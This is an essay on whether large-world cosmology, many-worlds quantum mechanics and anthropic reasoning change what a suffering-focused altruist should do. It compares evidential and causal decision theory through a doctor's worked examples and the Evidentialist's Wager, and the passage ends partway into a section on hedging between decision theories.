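# Multiverse beliefs, anthropic reasoning and astronomical stakes in decision theory

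## Large worlds, decision theories and the terms of the debate

Several theories in physics imply that reality extends far beyond what anyone can observe and contains a great many people almost exactly like any given person. A small literature in decision theory and ethics covers whether this should change how people choose, particularly those who mainly want there to be less suffering. It also draws on cosmology and on anthropic reasoning, which is reasoning from the fact of one's own existence.

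A doctor at the end of a long shift can spare a patient an hour of severe pain by walking back to the ward and giving him a painkiller. Suppose a million other doctors with the same character and habits of thought face the same choice, in places so remote that she can't affect them or their patients. Because they reason as she does, her giving the painkiller is evidence that they are giving it too. Philosophers disagree about whether that evidence should count for anything when she decides.

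### Where the other doctors might be

A large world is a reality, finite or infinite, big enough to hold very many agents similar to oneself. The simplest way for a world to be large is for space to be infinite. *The Multiverse Hierarchy* (Tegmark, 2007) assumes only that space is infinite and that the starting conditions of matter vary at random from region to region. A region of fixed size can hold only a finite number of different arrangements of matter, so every possible arrangement occurs somewhere and then repeats. To estimate the distance to a repeat, Tegmark counts roughly $10^{115}$ slots for protons in a volume the size of the observable universe. Each slot is full or empty, which gives about $2^{10^{115}}$ arrangements, so the nearest duplicate of that volume should be about $10^{10^{115}}$ metres away. His crude estimate for an exact copy of one person is $10^{10^{29}}$ metres,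 though he thinks the true distance is probably much shorter, because planets form and life evolves by the same processes everywhere. By comparison, the most distant visible objects are about $4\times10^{26}$ metres away.

Nobody can measure whether space is infinite, but astronomers can measure its curvature, expressed as a number, $\Omega_k$, that is zero if space is flat, negative if it is closed like the surface of a sphere, and positive if it is open. Closed space is finite, while flat and open space are infinite in the simplest case. *The Atacama Cosmology Telescope* (2025) gives $\Omega_k = 0.0019 \pm 0.0015$ from a combination of data sets, which is consistent with flatness, and concludes that a closed universe would need a radius of curvature above 343 billion light-years. A closed universe at that limit would hold roughly two thousand volumes the size of the observable universe,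 enough for many doctors but far too few to expect exact copies of this doctor.

Other recent measurements slightly favour an open universe. One combination of data in *SPT-3G D1* (2025), from the South Pole Telescope, differs from flatness in that direction by 3.0 standard deviations, and *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026), from a large survey of galaxies and quasars, finds a milder preference of about 2 standard deviations. The older outlier, from Planck satellite data, hinted at a closed universe instead, but *Intertwined Constraints in Extended Cosmologies* (2026) links that hint to a known anomaly in the data and concludes that flatness is broadly consistent with current observations.

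Even perfect flatness wouldn't show that space is infinite. *Cosmology and Philosophy* (2025) points out that relativity doesn't determine the topology of space, and a flat space can close up on itself like a doughnut and be finite. Infinite space is therefore a reasonable extrapolation from good data, and it will probably remain an extrapolation.

Inflation offers a different route to many universes. The theory posits a burst of extremely rapid expansion in the first fraction of a second, and it is the leading explanation of why the observable universe is so flat and uniform. In typical models the burst ends only in scattered patches, each of which becomes its own universe, while the space between them keeps stretching and makes room for more. Guth, in *Eternal inflation and its implications*, argues that inflation generically continues forever into the future and yields infinitely many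 of these "pocket universes", all unobservable from here. If something like string theory is also true, the constants of nature can differ from pocket to pocket.

That last idea appeals to physicists because it could explain why the cosmological constant, the energy of empty space that on the standard account speeds up the expansion of the universe, is far smaller than known physics would suggest. Janssen (2026), in *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse*, recounts how Steven Weinberg calculated in 1987 how large the constant could be without preventing galaxies from forming. His upper limit was about $10^{-118}$ of the natural scale, and the value that astronomers later measured was not far below it. If the constant varies between pockets, observers will find themselves only in pockets where it is small.

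This is suggestive, but it is not a detection. Janssen believes the evidence points to a multiverse but stresses that no experiment has verified either a multiverse or string theory. According to *Does a Fine-Tuned Universe Tell Us Anything About God?* (2025), a multiverse is a natural consequence of inflation, so the case depends heavily on whether inflation is correct. *Physics, Philosophy, Observers and Multiverses* (2024) rejects the multiverse of string theory and eternal inflation, finding no positive evidence for it and plenty against it.

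Physicists are also divided. In *Big Mysteries Survey*, Afshordi, Halper and colleagues (2026) polled 1,675 people through the American Physical Society's magazine. Asked about the early universe's uniformity and flatness, 50.8 percent chose inflation as the best explanation. On the values of the physical constants, 19.9 percent favoured observer selection in a multiverse, while 26.0 percent called the values brute facts. The survey was an open online poll, not a random sample, so the percentages describe only its respondents.

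Everettian quantum mechanics, also called the many-worlds interpretation, places the extra doctors in other branches of reality rather than far away. Quantum theory gives only probabilities for the results of most measurements. On Everett's reading, every possible result happens, each in its own branch. Janssen compares a measurement to tossing a biased coin with a 39 percent chance of tails. Both results occur, and tails comes up in 39 percent of the branches. The rival interpretations predict the same results for every experiment, so, as Janssen notes, experiments can't settle which is right, and the choice depends on which seems simpler and makes more sense. In the survey by Afshordi and colleagues, 11.0 percent of respondents picked many worlds, while 35.7 percent picked the traditional Copenhagen interpretation, on which a measurement leaves a single result. Gizmodo reported that 15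 percent picked many worlds in a 2025 survey by the journal *Nature*.

The doctor can't affect any of these places. Branches cannot communicate with one another. The space between pocket universes is still inflating, and it grows faster than anyone could cross it. Accelerating expansion also cuts off remote parts of our own space. Tegmark allowed that a traveller might eventually reach them if the expansion slowed down, but Janssen reports that modern data strongly favour expansion without end. In any case, nothing decided tonight can affect a doctor $10^{10^{29}}$ metres away.

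### Acting on causes and acting on evidence

Evidential decision theory (EDT) holds that one should choose the act with the best expected outcome conditional on performing it. Causal decision theory (CDT) holds that one should choose the act that can be expected to cause the best outcome. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, in *The Evidentialist’s Wager*, write the two quantities, evidential and causal expected value, as

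$$\mathrm{EEV}(A)=\sum_i P(O_i\mid A)\,V(O_i)$$

$$\mathrm{CEV}(A)=\sum_i P(A\Rightarrow O_i)\,V(O_i)$$

Here the $O_i$ are the possible outcomes, $V$ is the value of each, and $P$ is the agent's degree of belief. $P(O_i\mid A)$ is the probability of $O_i$ given that she does $A$. $P(A\Rightarrow O_i)$ is the probability that $O_i$ would occur if she were to do $A$. The value function is the same in both theories, so they differ only in which probabilities they use.

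Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, describe the disagreement between EDT and CDT more precisely. They divide the state of the world into factors an act influences and factors it does not. Both theories treat the first group the same way. For the second group, EDT uses each factor's probability conditional on the act, while CDT uses its unconditional probability.

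The standard test case is Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds 1,000 dollars. An opaque box holds either a million dollars or nothing. The chooser may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Earlier, a very reliable predictor put the million in the opaque box if she foresaw that the chooser would take only that box, and left it empty if she foresaw the chooser taking both. Suppose that the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, whichever way people choose. On EDT the sums are:

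- Opaque box only: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 dollars.
- Both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000 dollars.

So on the evidential calculation, taking one box is better by 979,000 dollars. On CDT, the contents are already fixed. Let $p$ be the chooser's probability that the million is there. One box is worth $1{,}000{,}000\,p$ and both boxes are worth $1{,}000{,}000\,p + 1{,}000$, so taking both is worth 1,000 dollars more whatever $p$ is.

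With these payoffs, EDT favours taking one box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05 percent of the time, so the predictor need not be nearly infallible. A weak correlation is enough to decide the choice when the stakes are large, and most of the arguments about large worlds depend on this.

Causal theorists reply that someone who takes one box arranges to get good news but gives up money. David Lewis charged in 1981 that EDT recommends "managing the news". Isaacs and Levinstein agree with him about EDT but think Newcomb's problem doesn't prove the point, partly because other theories also recommend taking one box. Under functional decision theory, for example, an agent considers what would happen if their decision procedure gave a different output wherever someone runs or simulates it, including in the predictor's head. CDT has more adherents than EDT, as MacAskill and colleagues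 acknowledge, but the debate is far from settled.

### What a million similar choices add

The correlation in Newcomb's problem is between a chooser and a predictor, whereas in a large world it is between choosers. Another agent is correlated with a chooser if, given the chooser's evidence, the chooser's making a choice raises the probability that the agent makes the same one, and anti-correlated if it lowers that probability. Neither relation involves any influence between them. Two doctors with the same training and temperament, like two thermometers in the same room, are correlated because of what they have in common.

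The stakes of a decision, on a given theory, are the difference in expected value between two acts. To see what correlation does to them, suppose that the value of the whole world is some fixed amount plus a contribution $v_j$ from each agent $j$ who does $A$ and not $B$. Subtract the evidential expected value of $B$ from that of $A$. The fixed amount cancels and what remains is

$$\text{Evidential stakes}=\sum_j \big[P(A_j\mid A)-P(A_j\mid B)\big]\,v_j$$

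where $A_j$ means that agent $j$ does $A$. The chooser is one of the agents, and for her the bracket equals 1. For everybody else it measures how far her act shifts the probability of theirs: positive for correlated agents, negative for anti-correlated ones, zero for the rest. On CDT all the terms but her own vanish, since she influences nobody else.

The formula assumes that contributions add up, that the sum is finite, and that her act gives her no evidence about how many agents there are. People have challenged all three assumptions.

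Let $A$ be giving the painkiller, and let $v_j$ be one hour of pain relieved. The causal stakes are one hour, however many other doctors there are. If the other million are perfect duplicates, certain to do as she does, the evidential stakes are 1,000,001 hours. If her giving the drug raises the probability that each of them gives it by only one percentage point, the stakes are 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1, or 10,001 hours. If 600,000 of them are correlated to that degree and 400,000 are anti-correlated to the same degree, the stakes are 2,001 hours. With an even split, they are one hour, the same as the causal stakes. The evidential stakes therefore depend on the size and sign of the bracket, which nobody has measured. MacAskill and colleagues call the number of correlated agents and the strength of the correlation "a thorny empirical matter".

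Often none of this changes what the doctor should do. If the relief outweighs the trouble of going back to the ward, it does so for the million other doctors too, and both theories favour the painkiller. The theories disagree when some of her reasons scale with the number of doctors and others don't. Say she is somewhat selfish and weighs her own walk back as heavily as five hours of a stranger's pain, but another doctor's walk as only a tenth of an hour. On CDT the balance is 1 − 5 = −4, and she goes home. On EDT, with the one-point correlation, the other doctors add 0.01 × 1,000,000 × 0.9 = 9,000 hours, and she goes back to the ward. Scale also matters to someone unsure which theory is right, and MacAskill and colleagues use it to argue that even a person who mostly believes CDT should usually act as EDT recommends.

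### What counts as better, and three questions to keep apart

So far the value of relief has been a simple count of hours. That fits the total view, on which the value of an outcome is the sum of the value of everything in it. On the average view, the value of an outcome depends on the average welfare of the individuals who exist. Suffering-focused views prioritize reducing suffering over creating happiness. They range from giving suffering extra weight to holding that no amount of happiness can make up for it.

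All three views favour the painkiller, but they respond differently to the size of the world. MacAskill and colleagues observe that giving one extra unit of welfare to each of $n$ people is worth $n$ times as much on the total view as on the average view, if the two views agree about a world with one person in it. So if the world grows while the proportion of correlated doctors stays the same, the doctor's causal stakes stay constant on the total view and her evidential stakes grow without limit. On the average view, her causal stakes shrink towards zero and her evidential stakes stay constant. The ratio between the two is the same on either view. A suffering-focused view differs from the other two mainly over whether it is good that more people exist, with more happiness and more pain.

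The probability of a large world may depend on anthropic reasoning as well as astronomy. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), one's existence favours hypotheses in proportion to how many observers in one's situation they imply. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), one should reason as if one were a random member of the actual observers in some chosen class.

People who write about large worlds often confuse three questions: how much suffering exists, how much difference the doctor's act makes, and what her act is evidence of. If a million other patients are in pain tonight, there are about a million more hours of suffering than she would have thought, whatever she does. Her act prevents one hour of pain, even if there are a trillion other patients. Calling a single painkiller a drop in the ocean confuses the first two questions, since a larger total reduces the share of suffering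 she prevents but not the amount. Her act might be evidence that one hour is prevented, or 10,001, or a million, but only someone who gives EDT at least some credence has a reason to use this number in her decision. Total suffering is the fixed quantity that cancelled out of the formula, so learning that it is far larger than anyone supposed is terrible news that, taken alone, gives the doctor no new reason to go back to the ward or to go home.

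## Whether a multiverse changes what someone who wants less suffering should do

In *Quantum Ethics?* (2008), David Pearce tries to work out how much suffering a multiverse would contain. Pearce is a utilitarian philosopher who wants humanity to use biotechnology to end suffering in all sentient life, a goal he calls the abolitionist project. If the Everett interpretation is true, he thinks, success would end suffering only locally, and most of the suffering in reality would continue.

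Pearce argues that most branches contain no life. Where life does evolve, ending suffering requires science, which requires language and tools, so only a small minority of branches with life ever produce a species that could do it. In branches where the meteorite missed and the dinosaurs survived, animals presumably keep eating one another indefinitely, and nobody in our branch can help them. Ending suffering in our branch wouldn't undo past suffering either, since Pearce accepts the "block universe" reading of relativity, on which past events are as real as present ones. Inflation and other speculative cosmologies might add further multiverses that also contain suffering.

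This is hard to check because it requires technological species to be rare, and the evidence for that comes from a single planet. Pearce allows that other lineages, such as ape-like marsupials, might also have developed technology. He also assumes that civilizations able to abolish suffering will nearly always do so, much as surgeons adopted general anaesthesia after a decade or two of controversy. If that is too optimistic, reality contains even more suffering than he thinks. However, some branches may contain far more minds than others, and Pearce concedes that the numbers get complicated if a few civilizations fill all the space they can reach with happy minds. That might console a classical utilitarian, but not a negative utilitarian, who gives minimizing suffering absolute priority.

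The bad news so far concerns places nobody can affect, but Pearce also draws a practical lesson. People treat very unlikely disasters as if they'll never happen, whereas on Everett's picture every physically possible disaster does happen, in branches of low density. On this view, quantum mechanics implies that every motorist leaves a "trail of mayhem" in some branches. He concludes that people should drive "ultracautiously" to minimize the number of branches in which they injure anyone.

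### A one-in-a-million drive

Suppose the doctor is at home when she gets a call from the ward. If she drives in, she will spare a patient the hour of pain he would suffer while a junior colleague sorted out his drugs with her over the phone. The drive has a one-in-a-million chance of injuring a pedestrian, who would then suffer 1,000 hours of pain. In this example, every hour of pain is equally bad.

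If there is one world, the expected harm of driving is 0.001 hours, or 3.6 seconds, against an hour's relief. She should go.

In Everett's picture each branch has an amplitude, a number whose squared size is the branch's weight, or measure. The weights add up to 1, and they match the probabilities that ordinary quantum theory assigns to the same results. Multiply the harm in each branch by the branch's weight, and the drive costs

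$$\sum_i w_i h_i = 0.000001\times 1{,}000 + 0.999999\times 0 = 0.001 \text{ hours.}$$

The result is again 3.6 seconds, because the same numbers go into the same sum. In Lit Hub's *If You Existed in Multiple Universes, How Would You Act in This One?*, the physicist Sean Carroll (2019) recommends this calculation for utility in general and concludes that many worlds shouldn't noticeably change anyone's ideas about moral action.

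Some of her one-in-a-million risk may reflect her ignorance rather than a share of branches. If a brake line has already cracked without her knowing, for example, the accident could happen in a large share of her branches. But chaotic processes constantly magnify tiny quantum differences (Qureshi-Hurst, 2023, *The Many Worries of Many Worlds*), so some of the risk probably does lie across branches. The total is the same however she divides the risk between ignorance and branching.

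In *Why the Many-Worlds Interpretation May Not Have Significant Ethical Implications*, Magnus Vinding, who also wants to reduce suffering, argues against Pearce that we should minimize expected suffering, whether there is one world or many, rather than the number of branches in which we hurt somebody. If a doctor driving to a patient in pain slows down enough to cut the risk of hitting a pedestrian by nine tenths, but arrives fifteen minutes later, she spares the pedestrian about three seconds of expected pain while her patient suffers fifteen minutes longer. Ultracaution makes things worse here, whether or not Everett's many-worlds picture is true. Slowing down might well be right if she were driving only for pleasure, but that would be equally true in a single world.

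Vinding grants that people should perhaps be much more careful than they are, but he doesn't think many worlds is the reason. I think the defensible part of Pearce's argument is psychological. Someone who believes that the pedestrian exists may stop rounding a small risk down to zero, and such rounding is a mistake even if there is only one world.

The verdict can change if she ignores the branches' weights and counts each branch equally. If there are two branches, one with the accident and one without, driving causes 1,000 hours of suffering in the accident branch. Phoning causes the patient an hour of suffering in each branch, or two hours in total, so she should stay at home. But the safe branch could just as well be divided into 999,999 branches, one for each slightly different way the evening might go. Phoning would then cause a million hours of suffering, compared with the same 1,000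 from driving, so she should drive.

In *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, Wallace (2009) writes that physics largely fixes what kinds of branches there are but not how finely to divide them. Qureshi-Hurst reports that he elsewhere compares asking how many branches exist to asking how many experiences you had yesterday, since you had many but no exact number. If the doctor divides reality into pieces of equal weight, counting them gives the same answer as weighting, but if she divides it any other way, she can get nearly any answer she likes. Counting also wouldn't reliably support caution. Driving slowly reduces the weight of the branches with an accident, but some accidents remain, and nobody can say whether they occupy fewer branches.

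Counting each branch in full also has stranger results. Carroll imagines a machine that only measures the spin of electrons, splitting the universe in two each time. If the universe contains more happiness than misery, switching the machine on would do more good than anyone has ever done, though nobody's life would be any different. Someone who thinks that suffering predominates would have to conclude that switching it on was the worst act in history.

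If each branch counts separately, the timing of suffering would also matter enormously. *Ethics in Many Worlds*, a forum post whose author says they are not an expert, describes a case in which each world becomes ten worlds every day, and a patient must choose between an hour at the dentist now and half an hour in ten days. By then there are ten billion copies of the patient, so the shorter appointment adds up to five billion hours. On this way of counting, someone who wants less suffering should accept almost any pain today to prevent a little pain next month. A philosopher of physics told the author that the argument probably depends on counting branches. If the total weight of the branches stays constant over time, as it does in standard quantum theory, the later appointment counts as only half an hour and the patient should wait.

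Vinding rejects the idea that value grows, but for a different reason. He follows physicists, including Tegmark, who identify Everett's branches with the distant regions of an inflationary multiverse. On that view, the copies existed all along and merely stop being alike. His conclusion doesn't depend on this identification, which is much more speculative than the claim that total weight stays constant.

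His comparison with inflation is more useful in the case of the drive. In a large enough space, doctors just like this one make the same trip, and about one in a million of them hits somebody. The victims matter no less for being far away, but the patients matter just as much, and there are a million of them for every injured pedestrian. So giving every victim full moral weight leads to ultracaution only if one forgets about everyone else. Vinding adds that altruists who follow anthropic decision theory, Stuart Armstrong's rule for agents who may have copies, would act the same way however many copies there are.

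### If it all happens anyway

The philosopher Alexander Pruss drew nearly the opposite lesson to Pearce's on his blog in 2021. He argued that if every outcome occurs in some branch, total reality is the same whatever we do. Relieving suffering would not eliminate it, because the helper would only end up in a branch without it while another branch still had it. Preventing evil would therefore be pointless as far as consequences are concerned.

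The doctor's choice affects how much weight each outcome has, though Pruss is right that the same kinds of thing might happen somewhere whatever she does. If she is a steady person and decides to phone, the branches in which she drives anyway, and the accidents in them, have very little weight. They have more if she decides to drive. Wallace represents an act as a physical transformation of the quantum state, so different acts lead to different total states. Using a quantum coin to decide doesn't change this, because each version of her still has to choose whether to do what the coin says.

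Pruss could reply that the laws and the initial state permit only one total history, including its weights, so she can't alter anything. Wallace answers that this is the old problem of free will and determinism, which a single deterministic world would raise in the same form. In the comments under his post, Pruss identifies himself as an incompatibilist, someone who believes that free will and determinism can't both be true. From that position, Everett's picture looks bad because it is deterministic rather than because it has many victims.

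His argument has more force against another view he mentions, David Lewis's modal realism, which holds that every possible world is as real as ours. Our choices don't affect what is possible, and the worlds have no weights for a choice to shift. One commenter tried to show that helping could still have a point under this view. Suppose two strangers are drowning, and you can save one while somebody else can save the other. Each of you will act if the other doesn't, so one person survives either way. If you care only about the number of survivors, it apparently doesn't matter whether you jump in. The doctor's case is different because no other branch makes up for her leaving her patient in pain.

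Pruss thinks branching also threatens duties that don't rest on consequences. If a person continues into every branch, she acts well in some and badly in others no matter what. If branching replaces her with new people, she never carries out any decision. He thinks duty fits best with a version in which each body has infinitely many minds, each following one branch, but he doubts that a mind could control which branch it follows. Carroll, however, expects rule-based ethics to stay the same, because its rules apply to actions rather than their results.

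I think whether a multiverse changes what someone should do depends on the rule they follow. A driver can't keep the rule "never injure anyone" if even careful drivers have some successor who hits a pedestrian. But "take reasonable care" still makes sense, because each successor can ask whether she was careful enough.

### Whether a low-weight victim counts for less

The whole case for business as usual depends on multiplying harms by the weight of the branch they occur in, and it isn't obvious that the doctor may do this. If there is only one world, "one in a million" is the chance that anyone gets hurt. In Everett's world somebody does get hurt, and one in a million is the weight of his branch, which isn't clearly a reason for his pain to matter less.

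Wallace's answer comes from decision theory. He sets out axioms that he considers requirements of rationality and proves that an agent who obeys them and knows the weights must treat the weights as probabilities. She will then make the same choices as someone in a single world where outcomes happen by chance.

Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, objects that the Everett interpretation gives people something new to have preferences about. On this interpretation all the branches are real, so an agent may care how welfare is distributed among them, and pain in a low-weight branch is still real pain. To use my own comparison, I might accept a one-in-a-million risk of agony to avoid a tedious journey. It doesn't follow that I may inflict agony on one person out of a million so that the rest of us can avoid the journey. Price objects that Everettians treat the second case as if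 it were the first.

Wallace replies that a ban on any suffering, however low its weight, conflicts with his continuity axiom. Roughly, this axiom says that if an agent prefers one act to another, a small enough change in the weights shouldn't reverse her preference. The reply works against an absolute ban but is weaker against someone who only gives extra importance to branches where people fare badly. The theorem implies that she must break some axiom, but she may see that as a reason to doubt the axiom. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* makes the related criticism, in a discussion of self-interest, that the proof begins after one has decided which outcomes are worth caring about and so can't settle that decision.

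Carroll gives an example where such a preference would matter. An experiment has two equally likely results, one wonderful and one mildly good for everyone on Earth. A person who cares only about equality would run it if there were only one world, because everyone would share the same result. With many worlds she might refuse, because people in one branch would do far better than people in the other. Carroll doesn't think inequality between people in separate worlds should matter much, and many will agree, but he doesn't claim that the preference is incoherent.

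In an earlier paper, *Quantum Probability and Decision Theory, Revisited*, Wallace has a sceptic take the objection further. The sceptic cares about his future selves because of how they are connected to him. He is connected in the same way to those in light branches and those in heavy ones, so he sees no reason to care about their weights. The same goes for strangers. The doctor cares about the pedestrian because being in pain is bad for the pedestrian, and the pain feels no better in a light branch. Lev Vaidman, who introduced the term "measure of existence" for a branch's weight, agrees that weight doesn't change how an experience feels. *Ethics in Many Worlds* quotes him as saying that he would see the same brightness however tiny his own measure was.

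If weighting meant that pain in a light branch was fainter or less real, this would be close to decisive. But a commenter on that post suggests that weight is a generalization of counting experiences, not a property of the experiences themselves. A utilitarian multiplies the badness of a headache by the number of people who have it, and nobody takes this to mean that each headache is milder when fewer people have one. *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'* (2009) similarly treats measure as an amount of consciousness, analogous to a number of minds. A passage in *One world versus many* (2009) proposes that successors in low-weight branches are fully real but "there is less of them".

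On this reading, the doctor can accept that the pedestrian's agony is as bad as any other and still multiply it by one in a million. But physics doesn't show that the reading is true. *Many Retrocausal Worlds* (2025) notes that Vaidman has to add a postulate about the sizes of worlds, and *One world versus many* warns that a measure of how much someone cares need not be a measure of how many there are. For now, saying that there is "less of" a person is a metaphor, though a fairly natural one.

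*Ethics in Many Worlds* also raises the worry that our welfare matters far less today than it did yesterday, because our branch has far less weight than its ancestor had. This need not affect the doctor's choices. Everything she can affect descends from the branch she is in, so she can divide all the weights by that branch's weight and use only the resulting ratios.

She could instead ignore the weights and compare people's complaints one at a time. If she drives, somebody suffers for 1,000 hours. If she phones, somebody suffers for an extra hour. The first complaint is much larger, so on this view she should phone. This avoids counting branches, and I don't think anything above refutes it as a moral view. But phoning also has terrible branches, such as one where her colleague mishears the dose. If weights make no difference, almost every act produces somebody with an appalling complaint,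 and she can't use the view to decide what to do. That seems to me the best practical reason to use weights, even for someone unsure what they mean.

### Less suffering, or none anywhere

Suppose the doctor does use them. Whether the size of reality matters to her still depends on what she wants.

A multiverse doesn't change what someone who wants to minimize total suffering should do, because the suffering she can't affect cancels out when she compares her options. Pearce also concludes that the abolitionist project still follows in our own part of the multiverse, and says that once people are absolutely sure they can do nothing about the other branches, perhaps they should forget those branches exist. He worries that infinite suffering would make this effort pointless and responds by doubting that physical infinities make sense, so the problem remains for anyone who thinks they do.

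Things are different if she wants extreme suffering never to happen anywhere. Taken literally, that goal has already failed, even without a multiverse, because extreme suffering has happened many times on Earth and the past can't be changed. A more interesting goal is that it never happens again, which is at least conceivable in a single small world. Pearce imagines that the last unpleasant experience on Earth and in the region our descendants can reach might have an exact date, a few centuries from now.

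A large world makes this goal recede quickly. Suppose there are $N$ other inhabited regions, each with an independent chance $q$ of containing extreme suffering in the future, and that the doctor can lower the chance in her own region by $\Delta$. She then raises the probability that reality is free of extreme suffering by

$$\Delta\,(1-q)^N.$$

If $q$ is one in a thousand and there are 10,000 other regions, the second factor is about 0.000045, so her influence on the goal is about 22,000 times smaller than if her region were the only one. She still prevents exactly as much suffering. With a million regions, her influence on the goal is negligible.

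Qureshi-Hurst argues that Everett's picture leaves even less hope. She borrows the concept of a horrendous evil from Marilyn McCord Adams and Stewart Sutherland, meaning an evil so bad that doing or suffering it gives a person reason to doubt whether her life could be a great good to her on the whole. If there is only one world, whether someone meets such an evil is a matter of luck. But if everything physically possible happens, it follows from the laws of nature that at least one version of every person is living the worst life physically possible for them. Qureshi-Hurst assumes that branching creates new worlds as real as ours, and acknowledges that not all Everettians accept this.

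She asks why a loving God would choose such laws, but her claim that joy and suffering aren't equal opposites doesn't depend on God. She argues that it would be wrong to cause someone intense pain just to feel an equally intense pleasure. She therefore rejects the view, which an optimist might hold, that the good balances the bad because the multiverse also contains the best possible version of everybody's life. *Is the Problem of Evil Made Worse by the Many Worlds Interpretation* (2022) makes the stronger claim that stopping one person's suffering must always come before protecting another's joy.

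The philosopher William Hunt at least starts on the optimist's side. According to *Many Worlds and the Problems of Evil*, he reasons that nobody can survey all the branches, applies a principle of indifference, and concludes that good and evil balance. I don't find this convincing. If I have no idea which of two sealed boxes is heavier, I have no reason to bet on either, but I also have no reason to think they weigh the same. Even an exact balance wouldn't answer Qureshi-Hurst, who denies that good makes up for horror.

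Even if she is right, her argument is about how to judge the whole of reality, and it gives the doctor little guidance. The doctor can't choose the laws of nature, as a creator could have, so if her goal is that no version of anyone should ever suffer horrendously, driving and phoning both fail to achieve it. She can stop using that goal to guide her actions, or she can replace it with the goal of reducing the weight of horrendous suffering. The new goal is again a sum, and it gives her the same local reasons as before.

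An intermediate position restores some of Pearce's caution. Vinding finds it more than plausible that a single case of torture is worse than infinitely many pinpricks. Suppose the pedestrian's injury would be that bad and the patient's hour of pain is mild. Then any reduction in the weight of the injury, however small, is worth more than sparing the patient, and the doctor should stay at home. The same values would give the same answer if there were only one world, because a one-in-a-million probability of the injury would still outweigh the mild pain. But they don't always favour staying at home. If a mistake over the phone has a one-in-500,000 chance of leaving the patient in agony as bad as the pedestrian's, the doctor should drive.

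## The argument that correlated choices make the stakes far larger

Distant suffering cancels out when the doctor compares her options, but other people's choices don't if her own choice is evidence about them. In *The Evidentialist's Wager* (*The Journal of Philosophy*, 2021), MacAskill and colleagues argue that such correlations should sway even an altruist who is almost sure that causal decision theory is correct.

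The argument has three premises. First, well-informed people still disagree about decision theory, so nobody should be certain of CDT. Second, the world probably contains a great many people who reason much like the doctor, which multiplies the stakes on EDT but doesn't change the stakes on CDT. Third, someone who is unsure which theory is right should hedge by following the one on which far more is at stake, even if she thinks it less likely to be true.

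The argument also applies to functional decision theory, which takes account of some correlations that aren't causal. A reader might give EDT no credence because of XOR Blackmail, a case in which it seems to recommend paying for good news, but may still face the same wager through functional decision theory.

### Ten doses or one

Suppose the doctor faces a version of Newcomb's problem with medicine in place of money, which MacAskill and colleagues call Moral Newcomb. Box A holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B holds ten doses if a predictor foresaw that she would take only B, and nothing if the predictor foresaw that she would take both. Each dose saves a life, and the predictor is right 99 percent of the time. On EDT the sums are:

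- Box B only: 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives.
- Both boxes: 0.01 × 11 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.1 lives.

EDT favours taking one box by 8.8 lives. CDT favours taking both by exactly one life, the dose in A.

The simplest way to hedge is to multiply each theory's expected value by one's credence in the theory and add the results. MacAskill calls this rule meta decision theory. If the doctor's credence in EDT is above about 10.2 percent, the rule favours taking one box even without assuming a large world. If her credence is only 1 percent, EDT contributes 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 lives in favour of one box and CDT contributes 0.99 lives in favour of two. The stakes on EDT would have to be 11.25 times larger for the two contributions to be equal.

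Now suppose that other people face the same problem, and that her taking one box raises the probability that each of them does so by one percentage point. EDT counts each other person's taking one box as 8.8 lives gained, because that choice is evidence about what is in that person's own box. With 1,025 such people, the stakes on EDT are 8.8 × (1 + 0.01 × 1,025) = 99 lives, while the stakes on CDT are still one life. One percent of 99 lives equals 99% of one life, so the two theories have equal weight, and adding one more person would favour taking one box.

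More generally, let $c$ be her credence in EDT, and let $K$ be the number of extra people she should expect to take one box if she does so herself. Hedging by this rule favours one box when

$$8.8\,c\,(1+K) > 1-c.$$

At a credence of 1 percent, $K$ has to exceed 10.25. Eleven perfect duplicates would be enough, as would eleven million people whose probabilities each shift by one in a million. At a credence of one in a million, $K$ has to exceed about 114,000.

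MacAskill and colleagues defend numbers like these as realistic by pointing to future people rather than to remote regions of space. They cite Nick Bostrom's estimate that Earth could sustain $10^{16}$ more human lives of normal length, and his much larger estimates for a future in which people settle space or most life is digital. If only one in a hundred million of those $10^{16}$ people were correlated with the doctor at one percentage point, $K$ would be a million. Bostrom's figures describe only what is possible, but a 1 percent chance of such a future would still leave $K$ at 10,000. The doctor may also causally influence some of these people, which CDT counts, but the wager rests on their resemblance to her, whether or not they ever hear what she did.

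*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) suggests that there may be a wager of this kind for anyone with any nonzero credence in EDT. That is too strong for a finite world, because a fixed number of correlated people also fixes $K$, and a small enough credence in EDT will then not support the wager. Every nonzero credence suffices only if the number of people has no limit, and the argument then runs into the problems of infinite value. Letting tiny credences decide is also controversial, and *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker 2024) makes that complaint about the corresponding rule for moral uncertainty.

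The shift of one percentage point is only an illustration, and the real shift might be zero. By the time the doctor chooses, she already knows what she wants and which arguments persuade her, so perhaps her choice tells her nothing new about people like her. Wilkinson (2022), in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, answers that similar people not only share desires but also respond to them in similar ways, and she learns how she responds by choosing. That seems right for someone who is still undecided. Someone who has already noticed that the argument persuaded her has probably learned most of this, so her final act shifts the probabilities very little. If there are $10^{16}$ people, even a very small shift may be enough to make the stakes far larger.

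It is harder to say how many of them will ever face a choice like this one. MacAskill and colleagues claim that the argument holds "across a wide variety of decision contexts", wherever EDT and CDT disagree. For an impartial altruist, such contexts are less common than this suggests. The two theories recommended the same choice about the painkiller until the doctor gave extra weight to her own walk. But they can also disagree when the effect depends on many people doing the same thing.

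Voting is an everyday example. Suppose a citizen abstains because a single vote almost never decides an election. When her friends object that democracy would collapse if everyone thought like her, she replies that hardly anyone does. A large enough world, though, may contain whole electorates of people who think like her, and her abstaining is evidence that they abstain too. On EDT this is a reason to vote, possibly a very strong one. But she abstains partly because she can see her neighbours voting, while people in an electorate of abstainers can see that their neighbours don't vote. Her choice is therefore much weaker evidence about what they do than it first appears.

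### Whether to hedge between decision theories

At a credence of 1 percent, the argument works only if a person should hedge between decision theories. The simplest alternative is that she should do whatever the correct decision theory recommends. On this view, she acts wrongly if she is mistaken about which theory is correct, no matter how uncertain she was.

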